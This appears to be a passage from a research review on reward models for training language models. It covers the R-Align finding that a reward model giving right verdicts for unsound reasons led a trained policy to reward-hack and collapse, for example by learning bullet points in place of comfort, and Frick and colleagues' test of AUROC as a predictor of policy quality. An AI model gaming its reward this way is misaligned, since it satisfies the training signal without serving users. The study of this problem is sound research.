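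Razin and colleagues also found that, among policies that had reached the same average r*, those trained on accurate rewards were usually closer to the starting policy, and much closer when the rewards were perfectly accurate. Staying close helps preserve abilities from earlier training, and it means r̂ scores fewer unfamiliar outputs. Someone who can train for a long time, or who wants to change a model as little as possible, therefore has good reason to prefer the more accurate reward even though training with it is slower.

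Reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can differ in how vulnerable they are to reward hacking. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. RRM-32B scored 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2 and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9%, and their scores were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The researchers used each model to train Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other policy kept improving.

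Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to correct verdicts reached for unsound reasons. For example, a reward model might rightly prefer a comforting reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points instead of offering comfort. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B did so for 20.1%.

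Two reward models are too few to establish the cause, and Qwen3-14B also had the advantage of belonging to the same family as the policy. But a second result supports the same explanation. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts, its accuracy barely changed, from 87.9% to 88.1%, while the share of unsound reasons rose from 20.1% to 29.0%. When they rewarded it only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, its accuracy was 92.0%, the share of unsound reasons was 14.6%, and the resulting reward model trained better policies. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the model's reasons matched them, so these shares depend on its judgment. The check also can't be used on a reward model that outputs only a number.

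### AUROC as a predictor

Of the researchers discussed in this section, only Frick and colleagues tested whether AUROC predicts the quality of a trained model. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. For each of 8,000 prompts, they sampled 16 answers from the original model. For each reward model, they took the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the answer at a randomly chosen rank as rejected, then trained a copy on these pairs with direct preference optimization. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the nine trained copies and three unmodified models.

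The choice of reward model made a clear difference. The best policy was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model and 1228 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error, including one trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model.

On questions with checkable answers, AUROC correlated more strongly with these ratings than the other measures did on the individual benchmarks, including some where the others did not predict the ratings at all. Averaged over all the benchmarks, AUROC and pairwise accuracy both predicted the ratings well. Part of AUROC's advantage may come from having more data, since it was computed from all 32 answers to each prompt and accuracy from only five pairs. AUROC was also computed on pooled, rescaled scores, so the result does not apply directly to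 within-prompt AUROC or to pooled AUROC on raw scores.

Pairwise accuracy on human votes, without AUROC, was the best predictor overall. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the ratings. It rose to 0.80 when they scored each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where r̂ is weak, which would make the weakest area more informative than the average. With only nine policies, though, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

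This experiment also favours measures of order, because the reward models affected training only through how they ranked the 16 answers. The sizes of the reward differences, and therefore reward variance, could not affect the result. Training with PPO, RLOO or GRPO does depend on those sizes, and it also requires r̂ to score new outputs throughout. Frick and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to such methods, and the studies that used these methods did not measure AUROC.
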